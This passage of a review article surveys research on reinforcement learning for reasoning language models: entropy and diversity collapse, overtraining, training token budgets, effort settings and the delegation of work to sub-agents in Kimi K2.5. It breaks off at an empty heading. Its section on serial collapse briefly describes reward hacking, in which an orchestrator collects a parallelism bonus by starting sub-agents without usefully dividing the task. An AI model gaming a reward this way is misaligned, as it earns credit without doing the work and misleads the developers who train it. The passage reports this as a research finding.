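Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, focus on the uncertainty of the model's next-token choices. In many training runs without any control on entropy, they found that it fell sharply early on and that performance levelled off as it ran out. They fitted the relationship with

R = −a·e^H + b

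where R is test performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for the run. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its predicted ceiling of b − a.

They also derived that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between how likely a token already is and how much training raises its logit. Reinforcing a token that is already likely reduces entropy, while reinforcing a rare one increases it. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that training on successful attempts lowers entropy and training on failed ones raises it.

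To test the explanation, Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for an open-source training library, reports average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. The better of their two methods, KL-Cov, raised it from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Falling entropy therefore seems to hold back accuracy.

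A fall in entropy is a weaker explanation for the loss of alternative solutions. In the worked example, the first step raises entropy from 0.90 to 0.96 because it takes probability away from the dominant wrong answers, but the odds still shift further toward the likelier of the two correct solutions. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real models, which gave less varied answers after training even though their token entropy had risen.

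Lochab and colleagues also tried KL-Cov on three models. Compared with GRPO, it raised average pass@64 in two and lowered it slightly in the third. They measured variety as the share of equations in each correct solution that didn't appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.174 with KL-Cov and 0.182 with GRPO, so keeping token choices uncertain did not make the correct solutions more varied.

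*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

### When one problem's training harms another

The explanations so far mostly concern one problem at a time. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, examine how training on one problem affects the others. Because all problems share the model's parameters, reinforcing a solution to one changes the probability of solutions to the rest. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of another solution is approximately

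η × K × A

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the rollout being reinforced, and K is the dot product of the two solutions' gradients. If K is negative, making one solution more likely makes the other less likely. The team calls this negative interference.

Researchers sampled four responses to each training problem from the base model before training, then tracked how each update changed the log-probability of the correct ones. These log-probabilities fell as training continued, and updates had increasingly large effects on problems outside the current batch. Average pass@256 on four mathematics tests fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

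A fall in log-probability doesn't prove the model has become worse at a problem. If training teaches a model to begin every response with a new word, the log-probability of all its old responses falls, even if it can still solve every problem. The team did find that interference between pairs of checkpoints correlated strongly with the change in pass@128. But both could grow with the amount of training between the checkpoints, so the correlation is only moderate evidence that one causes the other.

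They also describe a winner-take-all effect. Training tended to improve results on problems where the base model already gave correct solutions a high probability, and to worsen results where correct solutions were less likely. In one example, Qwen2.5-Math models began with two styles of reasoning, one using code and the other ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and the models gradually switched to it. This switch reduced coverage on Minerva, where code had been more accurate at first.

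Common safeguards did little to prevent these side effects. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far an update can change the probability of the rollouts in its batch. In the team's runs, the share of changes that exceeded the limit stayed stable within the batch but grew on problems outside it. The team argues that the usual KL penalty doesn't help much either, since it barely penalises a model for giving up responses that the reference model would sometimes produce.

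The team then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a different penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, pass@256 was 66.9% before training, 60.7% after GRPO and 71.7% after the new method. This fits their explanation, but the method changes two things, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding easy problems.

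### Training past the point of benefit

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. Further training can make the model more reliable on that problem but can't improve its pass@256. For a success rate p, pass@k rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1), which falls extremely fast as p increases when k is large.

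The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems on which at least seven of eight rollouts succeeded rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Over the last three-quarters of training, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, average accuracy (pass@1) on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

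Next, the team restricted updates to problems with a given number of successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Training on problems with more successes caused progressively larger declines.

The difference in coverage in this comparison could come from the kind of update as much as from the choice of problems. A model trained with plain GRPO would learn nothing from a group of eight failed rollouts, so the team used a variant that lowers the probability of failed rollouts even when all eight fail. Training on the hardest problems therefore only pushed the model away from wrong attempts, while training on the easiest problems only reinforced right ones.

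A milder version of the test gives better evidence. Using the same variant, the team skipped only the problems where six or more of the eight rollouts succeeded, so the model still learned from both successes and failures:

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| All problems, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
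| All problems, 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skipping the easiest problems | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |

Skipping the easiest problems recovered most of the lost coverage on both tests. Accuracy fell only slightly on OlympiadBench but by nearly 4 points on Minerva, so training on those problems had some benefit there. Each result comes from a single training run.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a fall in total coverage can hide gains. Across three held-out tests, the base model failed to solve 265 of 976 problems in 256 attempts. After two epochs of training, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 problems that the base model could solve.

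As in Wu and colleagues' counts of gained and lost problems, some of these changes could be luck, especially where the model solved a problem only once. The losses are better established than the gains, because 32 of the 152 losses at epoch 20 had five or more correct samples, compared with only 3 of the 38 gains.

### When two strategies survive

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce a model to a single strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with eleven numbers relabelled as arbitrary symbols. The model had to either apply a list of operations to a known value (evaluation) or find the starting value when given the result (inversion).

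Each type has a natural strategy. Working forward suits evaluation problems, and working backward from the result suits inversion problems. Either strategy can in principle solve both types, but the less natural one requires the model to set up and solve an equation. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on forward solutions, on backward solutions and on a random mixture of the two, using problems of two to five steps. They then trained all three with GRPO. Accuracy on problems of six to nine steps was as follows:

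| Fine-tuning examples | Before GRPO | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Mixed | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The mixed model began by choosing between the strategies at random. Within about 40 steps of training on the harder problems, it had learned to use the forward strategy for evaluation problems and the backward strategy for inversion problems. It kept getting better at carrying out the strategies after that. The forward-only model stayed at about 11% on inversion problems because it didn't discover the backward strategy during reinforcement learning.

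The researchers also trained mixed models on data in which 75% or 90% of the problems were evaluation problems. The share of forward solutions rose to match, but accuracy on the whole dataset stayed nearly perfect. The model kept the backward strategy even when only 10% of the problems needed it.

This differs from the Minerva example, where Qwen models largely stopped reasoning in code. One likely reason is that the wrong strategy in the arithmetic task nearly always failed on the harder problems, so the reward clearly favoured a different strategy for each type of problem. Both strategies were also common at the start, so GRPO sampled each often. Training is more likely to eliminate a strategy that is rare, or only slightly better on a few problems.

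The mixed model became narrower on each problem, since it stopped choosing at random. This narrowing was useful because it removed a strategy that usually failed. A model can therefore keep its variety across a whole dataset while losing it on each problem.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

Overtraining and negative interference each explain something the other leaves out. Overtraining suggests which updates do the damage, and interference describes how the damage spreads to other problems through shared parameters. Chen and colleagues measured their losses on problems outside the training set, so the damage must have spread in this way. Training on hard problems helps under both explanations, so that result doesn't favor either one.

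Overtraining and the drift differ more clearly on problems a model has already mastered. In the basic drift formula, narrowing slows as the success rate approaches 100%. GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every rollout succeeds. Chen and colleagues' variant kept reinforcing such groups, so the coverage it lost on the easiest problems may not be lost under GRPO. But ordinary GRPO also lost coverage in their experiments, with pass@256 on MATH-500 falling from 96.2% to 93.0%. Groups with both successes and failures must therefore cause at least some of the loss.

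Another possibility is that models narrow because they learn which method works best, as in *Select and Improve*. Graph colouring helps test this, because swapping two colours throughout a solution usually gives another valid solution that is no harder to find. On ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that RLVR reduced variety in at least two of the three graph-colouring comparisons. Differences in reliability are unlikely to explain this reduction, whereas drift and sampling noise would both be expected to cause it.

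If the drift dominates, training should usually favour the solution that was most common at the start, whereas if noise dominates, separate runs from the same model should often favour different solutions. Nguyen, La and colleagues found that their models increasingly produced responses that the base model already considered likely, which supports the drift explanation. A more direct test would be to repeat the training run with several random seeds, on problems whose solutions are all known, and check whether the same solution becomes the most common each time.

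## How training budgets teach a model when to stop

The reward also affects how long a model keeps looking for an answer. To save compute, developers limit the length of each rollout, and this limit is the training budget. A rollout that reaches the limit before giving an answer normally gets no reward, however close it was to a solution. Training therefore favours answering within the limit, and the model may keep stopping at about the same length after training, even when it is allowed to continue for much longer.

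### How a token cap turns a promising attempt into a failure

Suppose each attempt at a problem takes 2,000 tokens and fails 80% of the time. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and that the model checks its answers without error, stopping at the first correct one. A budget of 4,000 tokens allows two attempts, for a success rate of 1 − 0.8², or 36%. A budget of 16,000 tokens allows eight attempts, for a success rate of 83%. A model that has learned to stop after two attempts stays at 36% however large its budget is.

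*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with this model of repeated attempts, in which one attempt fails with probability p and all k attempts fail with probability p^k. Training can raise the success rate by lowering p or by raising k. Under a 4,000-token cap, only lowering p helps, because a third attempt would never finish. With two attempts, cutting p from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the success rate from 36% to 64%.

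If a model could check its answers perfectly, a third attempt after two wrong ones would do no harm, because stopping would also score zero. But real models often can't check answers reliably. Suppose a model's second answer has a 10% chance of being right. Under a 4,000-token cap, giving that answer scores 0.1 on average, while starting again scores zero because the model reaches the cap first. Under a 6,000-token cap, starting again scores 0.2 on average. The cap therefore determines whether the same right-or-wrong reward favours stopping or continuing.

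The penalty also falls on good reasoning. If three of eight rollouts succeed, a rollout that hits the length cap one line before the right answer gets an advantage of −0.375 (before any scaling), the same as one that ended in a careless wrong guess. Training then makes everything in the cut-off rollout less likely, including the step where the model rejected a wrong answer and tried something else.

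### Repeated attempts need a reliable check

The jump from 36% to 83% depends on the model recognising a right answer. Suppose it always accepts right answers but also accepts 30% of wrong ones. Two attempts then give a success rate of 31%, and eight give 45%. After eight attempts the model has nearly always accepted an answer, which is wrong more than half the time, so further attempts add almost nothing.

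Setlur and colleagues use the term "verification-generation gap" for the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. They compared two tasks using Llama-3.2-3B. In Countdown, checking whether an equation reaches the target is much easier than finding the equation. When multiplying long numbers without a calculator, the model had little ability to check its work.

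On Countdown, accuracy rose steadily and the chains grew longer as the training budget increased from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Models trained with 512 or 1,024 tokens also kept improving when given 8 to 16 times as many. On multiplication, accuracy levelled off once the training budget reached 2,048 tokens, and giving the trained model 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by 2% at most.

The team then fine-tuned the model on correct multiplication solutions that checked their intermediate steps. After this, reinforcement learning produced longer chains, and the model did improve with extra tokens. The comparison suggests that checking matters, but the solutions came from a much larger reasoning model, so they may also have taught the model to multiply better.

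### How failed attempts can lengthen a chain

Chains often grow during reinforcement learning, so caps must do more than penalize length. Setlur and colleagues attribute much of this growth to the updates from failed rollouts. When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, training lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the special token that ends the response. Some of the lost probability shifts to continuations such as "Wait", after which the model checks its answer or tries again. If the longer chains succeed more often, training reinforces them.

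Supervised fine-tuning has no such updates. It only makes the example solutions more likely, including the points at which they end.

To test the explanation, the team trained models with GRPO and with a version of it that ignored failed rollouts. On Countdown, ignoring failures made chain length and the number of attempts per chain level off, and accuracy fell. The model trained this way also tried fewer distinct equations during training, and its next-token entropy collapsed. On harder mathematics problems, the model that also learned from failures gained more from a doubled token allowance.

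A simpler simulation shows the process in two phases. At each step, a small softmax model either picks one of 100 actions, only one of which is right, or stops and scores zero. It starts out very likely to stop. With ordinary GRPO, its sequences grew from 15 actions to 45 on average, which gave it enough tries to find the right action. It then learned to go straight to that action, and its sequences shortened again. Without updates from failures, neither length nor reward increased. The language models never reached the second phase, probably because real problems seldom have such a direct route.

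Failed rollouts can also shorten a model's chains. A rollout cut off by the cap contains no end token, so the update makes the model less likely to continue rather than less likely to stop. Whether failures lengthen or shorten chains therefore depends on how many of them finish within the budget.

### Training with 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens

Setlur and colleagues first tested whether existing open models did better on AIME 2025 with a higher token limit. With 32,000 tokens, roughly 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets, the models did barely better than with 16,000.

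The team then trained models on easy mathematics problems with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token model did best when the test also allowed 4,000 tokens, but it didn't improve when the test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. It had learned to stop early, even on wrong answers. Long rollouts make the gradient noisier, and the 16,000-token model did worse at 16,000 tokens than the 8,000-token model. The 8,000-token model made the best use of extra tokens, improving up to about 24,000.

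The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. With the training budget fixed at 8,000 tokens, the team trained models on easy problems, on easy and medium ones, or on all three levels. The model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME 2025 with a budget of 32,000 tokens, although AIME problems resemble the hard ones. Hard problems often needed more than 8,000 tokens, so training on them at that budget penalized long attempts and shortened the model's chains.

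The *e3* recipe therefore raises difficulty and budget together. For each stage i, with problems Dᵢ and the current model πᵢ, it picks the smallest budget B, above some reasonable minimum, for which

J(πᵢ; Dᵢ, 2B) ≤ κ · J(πᵢ; Dᵢ, B)

where J is accuracy and κ is a constant such as 1.2. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems with 4,000 tokens, 40% with 8,000 and 44% with 16,000. Doubling from 4,000 improves accuracy by a third, so 4,000 is too small. Doubling from 8,000 improves it by only a tenth, so the rule picks 8,000. At that budget the model can finish most of its useful attempts, and the rollouts are no longer than they need to be.

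The team applied the recipe to Qwen3-1.7B, which was already a reasoning model. They trained it on easy problems with 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with 16,000. By their rule 24,000 would also have been safe for the second stage, but they lacked the memory for it. These are the pass@k results on AIME 2025 and on HMMT 2025, another high-school competition:

| Test and model | k = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
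|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, before *e3* | 35.5% | 41.4% | 47.0% | 52.4% | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| AIME, after *e3* | 43.8% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 60.8% | 64.0% | 67.2% |
| HMMT, before *e3* | 22.2% | 27.3% | 33.0% | 39.5% | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| HMMT, after *e3* | 24.7% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 44.1% | 50.8% | 56.1% |

The trained model also kept improving when the researchers doubled its allowance to 32,000 tokens. It gained more from this than a model did when the researchers repeatedly added "Wait" to make it continue.

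Setlur and colleagues take the higher pass@k as evidence that reinforcement learning did more than make existing solutions more reliable. They suggest that studies that found only narrowing used budgets too small for repeated attempts, or problems that didn't need them. The table supports this only in part. On AIME, the lead shrinks from 8.3 points at k = 1 to 2.0 at k = 32, which is less than one problem out of 30, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more than 32 attempts to overtake the trained models. For comparison, the *e3* team measured ProRL's pass@32 on AIME 2025 at 58.0%, against 52.5% for its starting model, yet ProRL fell behind that starting model on other tests with thousands of attempts.

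### A budget that looks large enough

Accuracy on familiar problems can be a poor guide to whether a training budget is large enough. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve polynomial equations, with budgets from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They tested every model with 4,096 tokens, so any differences came from training rather than the test budget.

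On new polynomial equations, pass@10 peaked at a training budget of 256 tokens and then fell slightly. It kept rising up to 4,096 tokens when the task was evaluating expressions with mixed arithmetic operations. A developer who looked only at the polynomial results would have chosen 256 and missed the further gains on arithmetic.

During training with budgets of 128 or 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then began to rise at almost the same moment that responses suddenly became shorter. These models had learned to answer with little intermediate working. With 4,096 tokens, responses grew longer throughout training. Xue and colleagues argue that the short-budget models learned a shortcut that suits polynomial equations but transfers badly. It's also possible that short budgets damaged the model's existing habit of working step by step, and that long ones merely left it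 intact.

The team found a similar pattern in small models that, like the one Cui and Ye studied, repeat their layers instead of writing a chain of thought. The models had to follow four jumps back through a sequence of symbols. Accuracy was close to 100% after about two passes on the kind of sequence used in training, but kept improving up to about 44 passes on sequences the researchers had held out of training by a numerical rule. Both experiments are small, and the researchers say some shortcuts could survive even with long training budgets.

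### What a length penalty rewards

A token cap has no effect on responses shorter than the limit. Many developers also subtract a little from the reward for every token, so that the model doesn't waste text on easy questions. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.02 per thousand tokens, a 2,000-token attempt reduces the reward by 0.04. To maximize its expected reward, the model should keep trying as long as each new attempt has more than a 4% chance of success. It should continue if that chance is 20%, but give up immediately if it is only 3%.

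This has the same form as the economists' stopping rule, except that the developer fixes the trade-off between tokens and correct answers during training. If a user later brings a problem whose answer is worth far more, the model still limits its tokens according to that trade-off.

GRPO can make a small length penalty much stronger. When all eight rollouts for a problem are right, the shorter ones score slightly higher, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. The same happens when all eight are wrong, so the model learns to stop sooner on the problems where it most needs to search. Developers can avoid this by penalising length only in correct answers. Even then, the penalty favours the shortest correct method, and a small bonus for brevity can shift a model's preference a long way, as the earlier calculation with a KL penalty showed.

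### Toggle

The Kimi Team met a version of this problem in its own models. Models trained under rigid budgets often failed to benefit from more tokens later and fell back on cut-down reasoning, which *Kimi K2.5* calls length-overfitting. The team's remedy, Toggle, switches the budget on and off during training. Every m iterations it changes between two rewards:

Phase 0: r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) if r̄(x) < λ or |y| ≤ budget(x), and 0 otherwise

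Phase 1: r̃(x, y) = r(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the ordinary reward for response y to problem x, r̄(x) is the average reward over the rollouts for that problem, |y| is the response's length, and λ is a threshold. The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses. The team estimates this budget once, at the start of training.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a problem's budget is 5,000 tokens. If six of eight rollouts are right and two of those six run over budget, those two score 0 in phase 0 and 1 in phase 1. If only two of the eight are right, the average is below the threshold and the budget doesn't apply in either phase. Toggle therefore enforces the budget only on problems the model usually solves, and it regularly lifts the budget so that long correct solutions can earn the full reward.

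On Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, Toggle reduced output by 25 to 30% on average with a negligible effect on accuracy. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. Even when the team trained only on mathematics and programming, output also became shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, though accuracy fell slightly. These results show that Toggle saves tokens. To test whether it also cures length-overfitting, researchers would need to compare models trained with Toggle to models trained with a fixed budget, while giving both more and more tokens.

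### How models learn effort settings

A developer can train a model to work under several different penalties for token use and let the user choose among them. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts roughly five or six effort settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

To train such settings, a developer puts the chosen level in the prompt and rewards a different length for each level. *SABER* (2025) describes one recipe. The base model first attempts every training problem, and the length of its output is used to estimate how much reasoning the problem needs. The problems are then sorted into easy, medium and hard, each with its own token budget. During reinforcement learning, the prompt names a mode, and the reward depends on the answer's correctness, the response's format, and how well its length fits the mode. The model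 learns to associate each mode with a stopping point.

A fixed token budget is awkward for users because they would have to know how hard a question is before asking it. *E1* (2025) therefore trains a model to follow a relative level of effort. At the maximum level, the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem.

Effort can also be a continuous number. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, accepts any value from 0 up to but not including 1. According to Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, "low" corresponds to 0.3, "medium" to 0.6 and the default, "high", to 0.9. The company says a larger value generally encourages more reasoning but doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response.

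Effort settings help with the mismatch between how strongly training discourages extra tokens and how useful those tokens are to the user, since someone with an important question can choose a higher level. But even at the highest setting, the training budget limits the length of the rollouts the model was trained on, so its behaviour beyond that length depends on whether the habit of searching carries over.

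### Working past the training budget in stages

One way around the cap is to divide a long search into pieces, each short enough to resemble the model's training. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, let a model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, then had it summarise its approach and conclusions in a paragraph or two. They discarded the reasoning and asked the model to continue from the summary, repeating the cycle as often as the total budget allowed. The model can still stop early within a cycle, but the procedure then prompts it to continue.

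The researchers began with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which almost always finished within 16,000 tokens when left alone. They then trained it to reason from summaries. For each training problem, the model went through three turns of reasoning and summarising. The researchers sampled new solutions from some of the summaries and rewarded the ones that reached the right answer. In a later stage, they also reused saved summaries as starting points, so the model could practise late turns without generating all the earlier ones.

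On problems from the November 2025 HMMT competition, the trained model's accuracy rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. The next table compares the model with others of the same size. In the rows with staged reasoning, the limit is 192,000 tokens on AIME and HMMT and 256,000 on FrontierScience, a set of expert-written science problems.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | HMMT, Nov 2025 | FrontierScience |
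|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one chain | 46.0% | 39.8% | 23.3% |
| After standard RL, one chain | 54.8% | 48.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, one chain | 81.3% | 62.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model, in stages | 59.4% | 56.7% | 29.5% |
| After standard RL, in stages | 66.0% | 60.2% | 33.5% |
| After staged training, in stages | 74.9% | 66.3% | 34.1% |

On HMMT, working in stages raised the original model's accuracy by 17 points before any special training, and training added another 10. So the original model could make good use of more tokens, but it had not done so because it tended to finish within 16,000. The reasoning-specialised Thinking model was still the best of these on AIME, although that test is older and its problems are more likely to have appeared in training data.

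Accuracy was lower when the summaries gave only the previous answer, and highest when they were at least two paragraphs long. Passing on the complete reasoning also worked less well than passing on a summary, perhaps because it made the input much longer than any in the model's training. Cutting each turn from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 made little difference, but at 4,000 nearly half the chains ended unfinished and accuracy fell substantially.

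The team also tried problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 separate attempts. Sixteen staged runs of 256,000 tokens solved about 20% of them with the original model and nearly 35% with the trained one. Sixteen runs of sixteen turns also make 256 chains, so the staged search solved some problems that the same number of separate chains had not. Some of this could be luck, since a model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of solving it at least once in another 256 attempts.

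### Compute extrapolation

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) defines compute extrapolation as improvement that continues when a method uses more compute per task than it did in training. He sets the training level N so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less, so that one unusually long training task doesn't change the measurement.

Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain past N divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. For example, if a model scores 60% at N and the trend predicts 70% at ten times N, an actual score of 65% there gives a slope of 0.5, and a score of 60% gives a slope of zero.

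Few studies report N, but the training caps give a rough idea of it. The *e3* model improved up to at least twice its 16,000-token cap. Wu, Qu and colleagues estimate that earlier single-chain methods stop improving at about three to four times the training budget. Their own model was still improving at 32 times the length of one training chain. That is about 11 times the combined length of the three turns it worked through on each problem, and reused summaries reduce the multiple further.

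Tillman thinks that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had little or no ability to extrapolate, and that leading developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easiest in mathematics and computer security, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. Reliable checking was also important in the *e3* experiments.

The evidence for commercial models is indirect, because outsiders don't know how much compute each task received in training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute. This could mean that they extrapolate better beyond their training budgets, but it could equally mean that those budgets were larger and already covered the extra compute. Either way, a score at a fixed budget increasingly understates what the models can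 do with more compute.

### Longer chains and wider search

A model that uses more tokens may not be trying more approaches. In the example of repeated attempts, eight tries raised the success rate from 20% to 83% because each was independent. If each new try instead has a 50% chance of repeating the one before, the chain is just as long, but the success rate falls to 62%. If every try repeats the first, the success rate stays at 20%.

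The *e3* experiments give some direct evidence of wider search. On Countdown, the researchers extracted the equations from each chain and found that training on failures led to more distinct attempts. They had no such count for ordinary mathematics, where longer chains could be mostly extra checking. Past a certain length, their model began to repeat earlier passages, and they call this repetition the main obstacle to longer training budgets.

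Wu, Qu and colleagues had a language model classify what the original model did after reading each summary. The original model most often checked the earlier work. Its second most common response was to deliberately try a different strategy, and in many other cases it repeated the old strategy without checking it. It rarely started again without using the summary. Staged reasoning therefore involves a fair amount of new search, but much of its extra compute goes into checking what the model has already found.

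Some products now offer parallel work as a separate option. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6's Ultra setting uses about the same effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

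## Breadth in agents that can delegate and explore

A model that can start sub-agents has another way to widen its search, but it may still do all the work itself. The orchestrator, the model in charge of the task, makes this choice as it makes any other, by writing its next tokens. If those tokens call a tool that creates a sub-agent, the surrounding software starts another model with its own instructions and context (the text it can read), then returns the result to the orchestrator.

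*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system that presents sub-agents and tools, such as web search, in the same format and lets the orchestrator call several at once. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator first writes a plan that marks which subtasks depend on others. For example, if the task is to rank 30 companies by profit, 30 sub-agents could each look up one company at the same time, but the ranking has to wait for all of them. The orchestrator then reads the results and either plans another round or answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the field up to May 2026 and finds no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop.

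### Serial collapse

Zhang considers Kimi K2.5 the clearest public example of an orchestrator that learned to delegate through reinforcement learning. It can direct up to 100 sub-agents. The Kimi Team describes serial collapse, the tendency to leave everything to a single agent, as a local optimum, where small changes to the model's behaviour worsen its results even though a large change would improve them.

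Suppose an orchestrator works alone in 95% of its rollouts, and 40% of those succeed. In the other 5% it delegates, but its instructions are vague and only 30% succeed. With practice, delegation might succeed 60% of the time. But because it currently succeeds less often than working alone, training makes it rarer. The orchestrator also gets little practice at delegating, since 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain no delegation.

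The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed. When a group of agents fails, the final reward doesn't show which one was at fault, and the final answer can be right even when a sub-agent made a mistake. With the sub-agents fixed, the team could treat their outputs as information from outside the model, like search results.

To prevent serial collapse, *Kimi K2.5* adds two bonuses to the ordinary reward:

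r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures success on the whole task, r_parallel rewards starting sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that they complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the bonuses. In the example above, bonuses of 0.15 per delegated rollout would raise the average reward for delegating from 0.30 to 0.45, above the 0.40 for working alone. The orchestrator would then delegate more often and get the practice it needs.

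The parallelism bonus is also open to reward hacking. An orchestrator can collect it by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which the team calls spurious parallelism. The team added r_finish to discourage this, since a sub-agent is less likely to complete a meaningless assignment. This is only a partial remedy, because an orchestrator could still assign subtasks that are trivial to finish.

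The team gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that the final model is optimised for success on the task. If the 0.15 bonus stayed, the orchestrator would keep delegating even where working alone succeeds more often. But serial collapse could return if the bonus disappeared before the orchestrator had learned to delegate well. In the team's training run, accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel both rose gradually.

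### Critical steps

The team also changed how it counts steps, which keeps up the pressure to delegate after the bonuses have gone. It divides each attempt into stages and counts only the longest branch in each:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i,t is the number sub-agent i takes in that stage. Suppose a job takes one agent 60 steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to divide it evenly among three sub-agents, the job takes 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps. If it instead divides the work into parts of 5, 5 and 50 steps, the job takes 1 + 50 = 51. Under a limit of 30 critical steps, only the even split finishes.

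This limit works like the token caps that teach models to stop early, but it favours spreading the work out. The team also wrote training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as consulting many independent sources, but did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

Critical steps measure time rather than total computation. Ten useless sub-agents would leave the count at 21 as long as none of them ran for more than 20 steps. The measure gives the orchestrator no reason to create them, but it doesn't penalize them either.

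### Results from the swarm

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three tests. BrowseComp tasks require information that is hard to find on the web, and WideSearch tasks require many facts at once. The team designed the third test, which is in-house, to suit parallel work.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
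| In-house test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent.

Wider search may explain only a small part of the BrowseComp gain. The single agent achieved most of the improvement without sub-agents, reaching 74.9% when it could discard its accumulated history each time its context filled up. A swarm also avoids filling a single context, because each sub-agent has its own and returns only its results. The swarm could also do more work in total, because on BrowseComp the orchestrator had up to 15 steps and each sub-agent had up to 100.

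### More agents without more speed or accuracy

*SwarmBench* tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, including downloading batches of files, tracing system failures to their causes and writing long surveys. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or answer by themselves, so the benchmark measures how well a model delegates but can't detect serial collapse.

Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, yet its average score of 32.8% was the second lowest. GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5%. Qwen3.5-397B also had a high parallelism rate and came third, so running many agents isn't harmful in itself. Parallel work saved the most time for Gemini 3 Flash, which ran only a moderate number of sub-agents. The time saved depends on whether the sub-agents repeat each other's work and whether the orchestrator has to wait for a slow one.

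Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model with scores both as an orchestrator and alone. Delegating raised its average from 23.8% to 33.1%, but it did better alone on batch downloads (40.1% against 34.3%) and on tracing failures (3.2% against 2.0%). Some of the average gain may have come from its sub-agents, because orchestrators could choose them from several models.

Spending more generally improved results on mathematics and batch downloads, but not reliably on five of the other six tasks. When a language model graded the orchestrators, they scored lowest on combining the sub-agents' results.

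### Agents that divide a search among themselves

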